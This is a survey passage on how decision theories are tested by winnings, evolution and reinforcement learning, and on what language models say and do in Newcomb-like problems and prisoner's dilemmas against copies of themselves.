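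Greene's method also answers Bentham's Bulldog, who observes that evidential agents tend to be healthier in the smoking lesion problem because they smoke less. In Greene's experiment, switching people to evidential decision theory leaves the number of lesions unchanged and only deprives them of smoking.

By this standard, Greene finds earlier theories incomplete. McClennen's resolute planner loses whenever nobody warns her of the prediction. Meacham's cohesive agent, if she reasons causally, one-boxes only if she would have thought, before having any evidence, that there was more than roughly a 0.1% chance the prediction was still to come. It is unclear what could determine that probability. Greene also excludes predictions made before the agent was born, because the theory she follows cannot have caused them. Functional agents would one-box in some of those cases, so his test doesn't fully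 support them either.

Testing theories by average winnings gives a clear result in Ahmed's variant of Death in Damascus. For $1, the man can buy a coin whose fall Death cannot predict. Half of those who buy it survive, and nearly everyone else dies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a causal agent refuses the coin, because his calculation already gives him at least an even chance of surviving in one of the cities. In defence of causal decision theory, Greene suggests that if Joyce is right that the man ends up indifferent between the cities, the man must break the tie somehow, and he can compare a method that Death can predict with one that Death can't.

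The functional theory as published may also fail the test of winnings. According to *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, an agent who knew she was about to enter certain games between players in different positions would adopt updateless decision theory instead. The objection may not apply to the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent chooses a whole policy.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He adds two variables to a causal model, one for the theory an agent follows and one for her beliefs about how the world works. He then measures performance by imagining an intervention that imposes one theory on a whole population, as education or government policy might. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is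 his own "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises her estimate of what her own utility would be.

For example, suppose smoking is harmless, 60% of people would gain 10 from it and 40% would lose 5. Sjölander defines causal decision theory in terms of the average effect in the population, which is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so all his causal agents smoke and gain 4 on average. Agents who follow the personal theory smoke only if they themselves would gain from it, so their average gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6. But Lewis's formula for causal decision theory already uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities, so many causal theorists would regard the personal theory as causal decision theory.

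A measure of this kind depends on when the intervention takes place. A government, like the causal agent who rewrites herself at noon, would impose one-boxing if Newcomb's predictor had not yet examined people, and two-boxing if it had. The measure also counts benefits to other people in a theory's favor. If all of Hofstadter's friends had to cooperate, each would earn three times as much as if they all defected, but a friend who cooperated alone would earn nothing. The measure therefore suits someone choosing a theory for a society better than someone choosing one for herself.

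Topper (2020) instead tests decision theories through evolutionary competition. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, agents who follow functional decision theory compete directly against agents who follow other theories. Topper also reports that functional agents do well in classical games, and argues that people should use whichever theory maximises utility most effectively until a better one appears.

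The result of such a contest depends on what the agents can learn about one another. Suppose functional and causal agents meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once, with Hofstadter's payoffs, and the more successful type spreads. If agents can recognise each other's type, functional agents cooperate among themselves and defect against the rest. When functional agents make up 10% of the population, they average $1.20 and causal agents average $1, so the functional type spreads. If agents can't recognise each other's type, causal agents earn more, as in Dai's mixed population, until the functional share shrinks to a third. Functional agents then start defecting too, and everyone earns $1.

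## What trained agents and language models do in Newcomb-like problems

Unlike the agents in Topper's contest, a system trained by reinforcement learning doesn't start with a decision theory. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Its designers may want it to reason in a particular way, but training favours any behaviour that earns reward, whatever reasoning produces it.

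Oesterheld (2019) distinguishes the decision theory an agent uses to maximise its reward from the one its overseer uses to score the agent's acts and assign that reward. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem and the overseer never looks inside box B. If the overseer scores acts by the causal formula, taking both boxes earns 1,000 points more than taking one, so an agent that maximises reward takes both, even if it reasons evidentially. If the overseer instead conditions on the act, taking only box B scores far higher, so even a causal agent does that.

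### Learners that value one action at a time

When the reward comes directly from the boxes, what an agent learns depends on what the predictor forecasts. If he forecasts each individual act with 99% accuracy, including acts the agent picks at random, an agent that averages what each act has earned learns by trial and error to take one box, which is the evidential answer. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified standard learning algorithms learned the choice with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

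In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied a predictor who knows the probabilities in the agent's policy but not which action it will draw. They consider this more realistic for AI, because a program can act almost randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. In their version, box A holds 5, and box B holds 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking one box. The average rewards are:

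- taking one box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 10p + 5
- following the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take only box B, which earns 10. But the agent finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, however often box B is full. It therefore takes both more often, box B is full less often, and the agent ends up earning 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a result about agents that store an estimated value for each action. If such an agent eventually almost always picks the action it values most, and its estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on, then every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. Otherwise it would learn that another action was better and change its policy. This condition is a version of Jeffrey's ratifiability. The result assumes that the agent keeps trying every action. An agent that stops exploring early may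 keep taking one box because it never learns that taking two would pay more.

A policy is ratifiable against an opponent who always has the same policy as the agent if it forms a Nash equilibrium when both players use it, and only then. An agent that can settle only on ratifiable policies can therefore settle only on defection in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Some agents never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but a common type of learner almost always picks the action it currently rates best, so it cannot keep to an even mix. Another type shifts its probabilities gradually as its estimates change. In experiments, it usually reached the ratifiable mix in an uneven version of the problem if its exploration faded slowly enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which this second type almost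 surely never settles.

Milder versions of these problems are likely to arise in ordinary life. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns a self-driving car to drive carefully or aggressively each day, and nobody else on the road knows which. The careful days may go better. But if these cars always drive carefully, people who know this may cut in front of them, so careful driving would work less well as a policy than it did in the experiment.

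The theorems don't cover agents that assign values to whole policies. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work found that these agents usually converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. The theorems also don't cover methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers commonly use to train language models.

### Agents that prepare for the worst case

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Where such an agent has grounds for assigning probabilities, it averages as usual. Where it has none, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, it keeps a set of candidate models and judges each policy by the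 model under which that policy does worst:

- value of a policy = the lowest value of λ × E(reward) + b among the candidate models

Here λ is a weight and b is an offset that starts at zero in the simplest case. When an observation rules out a branch of events, the agent adds to b the reward it would have expected in that branch. It therefore still counts branches that did not happen, as an updateless agent does. The rule is meant to keep the agent dynamically consistent.

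In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). Always taking one box earns an average of 10α dollars, and always taking both earns 10 × (1 − α) + 1. These averages are $9 and $2 at 90% accuracy, and they are equal at 55%. In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below.

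This result is limited evidence about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The agent also had no Knightian uncertainty, so the worst-case rule made no difference, and any agent that maximised expected reward over policies would have chosen the same way. For the comparison with causal decision theory, they argued what a causal agent would do but did not run one.

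They did run a contest against classical agents in a different problem. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 70%, and the other gives the same reward with probability 30%. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with a prior probability for it. The table gives each agent's median regret, which is how much expected reward it lost compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

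| | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with an accurate prior | Bayesian agent with a 1% prior for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of worlds are risky | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% of worlds are risky | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 (its prior is accurate here) |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly expects safety, but no better than one whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent has. These experiments therefore support worst-case reasoning as protection against a bad prior, but they provide little evidence about Newcomb's problem.

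### What language models know and what they recommend

Language models are trained on human writing before any reinforcement learning, and that writing includes arguments for most of the theories. DTBench, from a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures a model's knowledge of these theories separately from its preference among them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, such as the question of what causal decision theory recommends in a given case, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper checked them independently.

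*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. Mistakes about what the theories recommend therefore can't explain much of what this model favours.

Oesterheld and others found in 2024 that models which did better on the factual questions also gave more evidential answers to the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested them, repeats this finding and adds that both scores rise when a model spends longer reasoning. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.8 across all developers, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. But among Anthropic's main models, the release date predicts attitudes as well as the factual score does. Better reasoning may lead models to evidential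 answers, or newer models may have trained on more text that favours them, for example from LessWrong.

"Evidential" may also be the wrong label, because evidential and functional decision theory agree on most of the attitude questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that the functional and evidential answers matched, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that they differed, and it chose the functional answer 10 times. One of these cases was XOR blackmail, in which the model refused to pay. But the model recognised the problem, named Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and noted which answer seemed to be expected. Its refusal may reflect its memory of the paper more than how it would treat an unfamiliar demand for money.

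The attitude score can also mislead in the other direction. Cooper points out that some answers are scored as causal even though a person could give them without favouring causal decision theory. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a colleague's program will train an agent to behave more as causal decision theory recommends, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as causal but may only express a view about an assistant's duties.

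A model's stated opinion can also change with the wording of the question. When experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 which decision theory is correct, it named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. But a user found in another test that Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, and one box when told to set aside what most philosophers think. Such answers are evidence about which arguments a model will endorse in that conversation, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent built on the model would cooperate with a copy of itself during a task.

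### Changing the payoffs and adding the lesion

In early 2026, a blogger ran a small test to look for the reasoning behind the answers. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, all said they would take one box in the standard problem. The blogger then asked whether they would still take one box if box B could hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes, and Gemini became much less confident.

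With a 99% accurate predictor, one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and two are worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01. An evidential or functional agent should therefore take both unless the predictor is more than about 99.95% accurate, contrary to the blogger's suggestion that a principled one-boxer would not switch. DeepSeek made this calculation and switched to two boxes. Grok 4 got nearly the same figures but still took one box, so either it assumed a more accurate predictor than the one in its calculation or its choice did not depend on the calculation.

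The blogger also asked the models about the smoking lesion problem. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer, and the others chose to smoke, though Kimi was not very confident. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box and smoking, but an evidential agent who accepts the tickle defence can give the same answers, so the test does not show which theory produced them. It also does not show how stable the answers are, because the blogger asked the questions in one continuing conversation and did not collect a large sample.

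### Training a model against its own copies

Even if models mostly lean away from causal decision theory, further training could push them towards it. The same system card mentions an argument that reinforcement learning favours causal reasoning, because many of its algorithms select actions that cause high reward. In August 2026, researchers tested this on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by training it on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

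For each of 32 prompts, the researchers collected 16 answers at a time. They scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far it was above or below the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect:

- A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, and averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15 = −0.07.
- A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, and averages (8 × 2)/15 = 1.07.
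- The group averages 0.5, so training discourages cooperating and encourages defecting by the same amount.

This happens whatever the split, even though each member of the group earns 1 if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects. Bell and colleagues' result involves the same pressure but a different training method.

Training Kimi on one kind of choice also changed its opinions on abstract questions. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before when asked which decision theory is correct, across 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and two moved the other way.

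Kimi's new opinions were not consistent, however. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But it returned to its earlier view when the question mentioned LessWrong, a forum where most people favour cooperating. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this problem, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training.

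One reader who generally prefers functional decision theory objected that it should probably recommend defection in this setting too. The reason is probably the scoring rule. If all 16 answers match, each scores exactly average, so none is reinforced, whether they all cooperate or all defect. If they differ, the cooperators always score below average. An agent that cared about being reinforced would therefore gain nothing by cooperating, even if it expected its copies to do the same. On this view, Kimi's defection was not a mistake of causal reasoning, and its opinions may have changed because people associate defection with causal decision theory. The objection is weaker if the agent cares about the points described in the prompt, since everyone gets more of those when everyone cooperates.

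The researchers say the experiment shows only that such an effect is possible. They chose a simple setting so the effect would be easy to detect, and they expect the pressure towards causal reasoning to be weaker and noisier in ordinary training with several agents. The experiment also shows behaviour changing a model's opinion, so it doesn't establish that changing the opinion would change the behaviour.

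### Telling models how alike they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues measured choices directly by describing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma to nine models. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each step. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

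| Model | How often it cooperated as the score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at 0%, and always from some point between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-4o | Sometimes at every score, with a slow rise |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then down to never |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |

Changing the score moved six of the models from 0% to 100% cooperation. The exact points at which they switched are less certain, because each step had ten answers. Some switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

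Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning the players wrote before choosing. Nearly all the players considered their own payoff, and few mentioned the total for both. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. This suggests that the models mostly cooperated because they expected to gain from it, not out of concern for the other player. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected even when the score was 100%, as a causal agent would.

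Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium to describe this behaviour. A player who considers changing her strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep to the old strategy. If b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if b is 1, the players choose whichever shared strategy is best for them. If both players are cooperating under Hofstadter's payoffs and one starts to defect on a small fraction of occasions, she gains $2 on each of them and loses $3 each time the other defects in turn. Cooperation is therefore stable only if 3b is at least 2, so b must be at least two thirds.

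The models did not always treat the score as evidence in this way. Some cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable, which gives an evidential agent very little reason to cooperate. Some of these models are therefore partly responding to the mention of similarity, and an opponent might be able to exploit them just by claiming to be like them. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.
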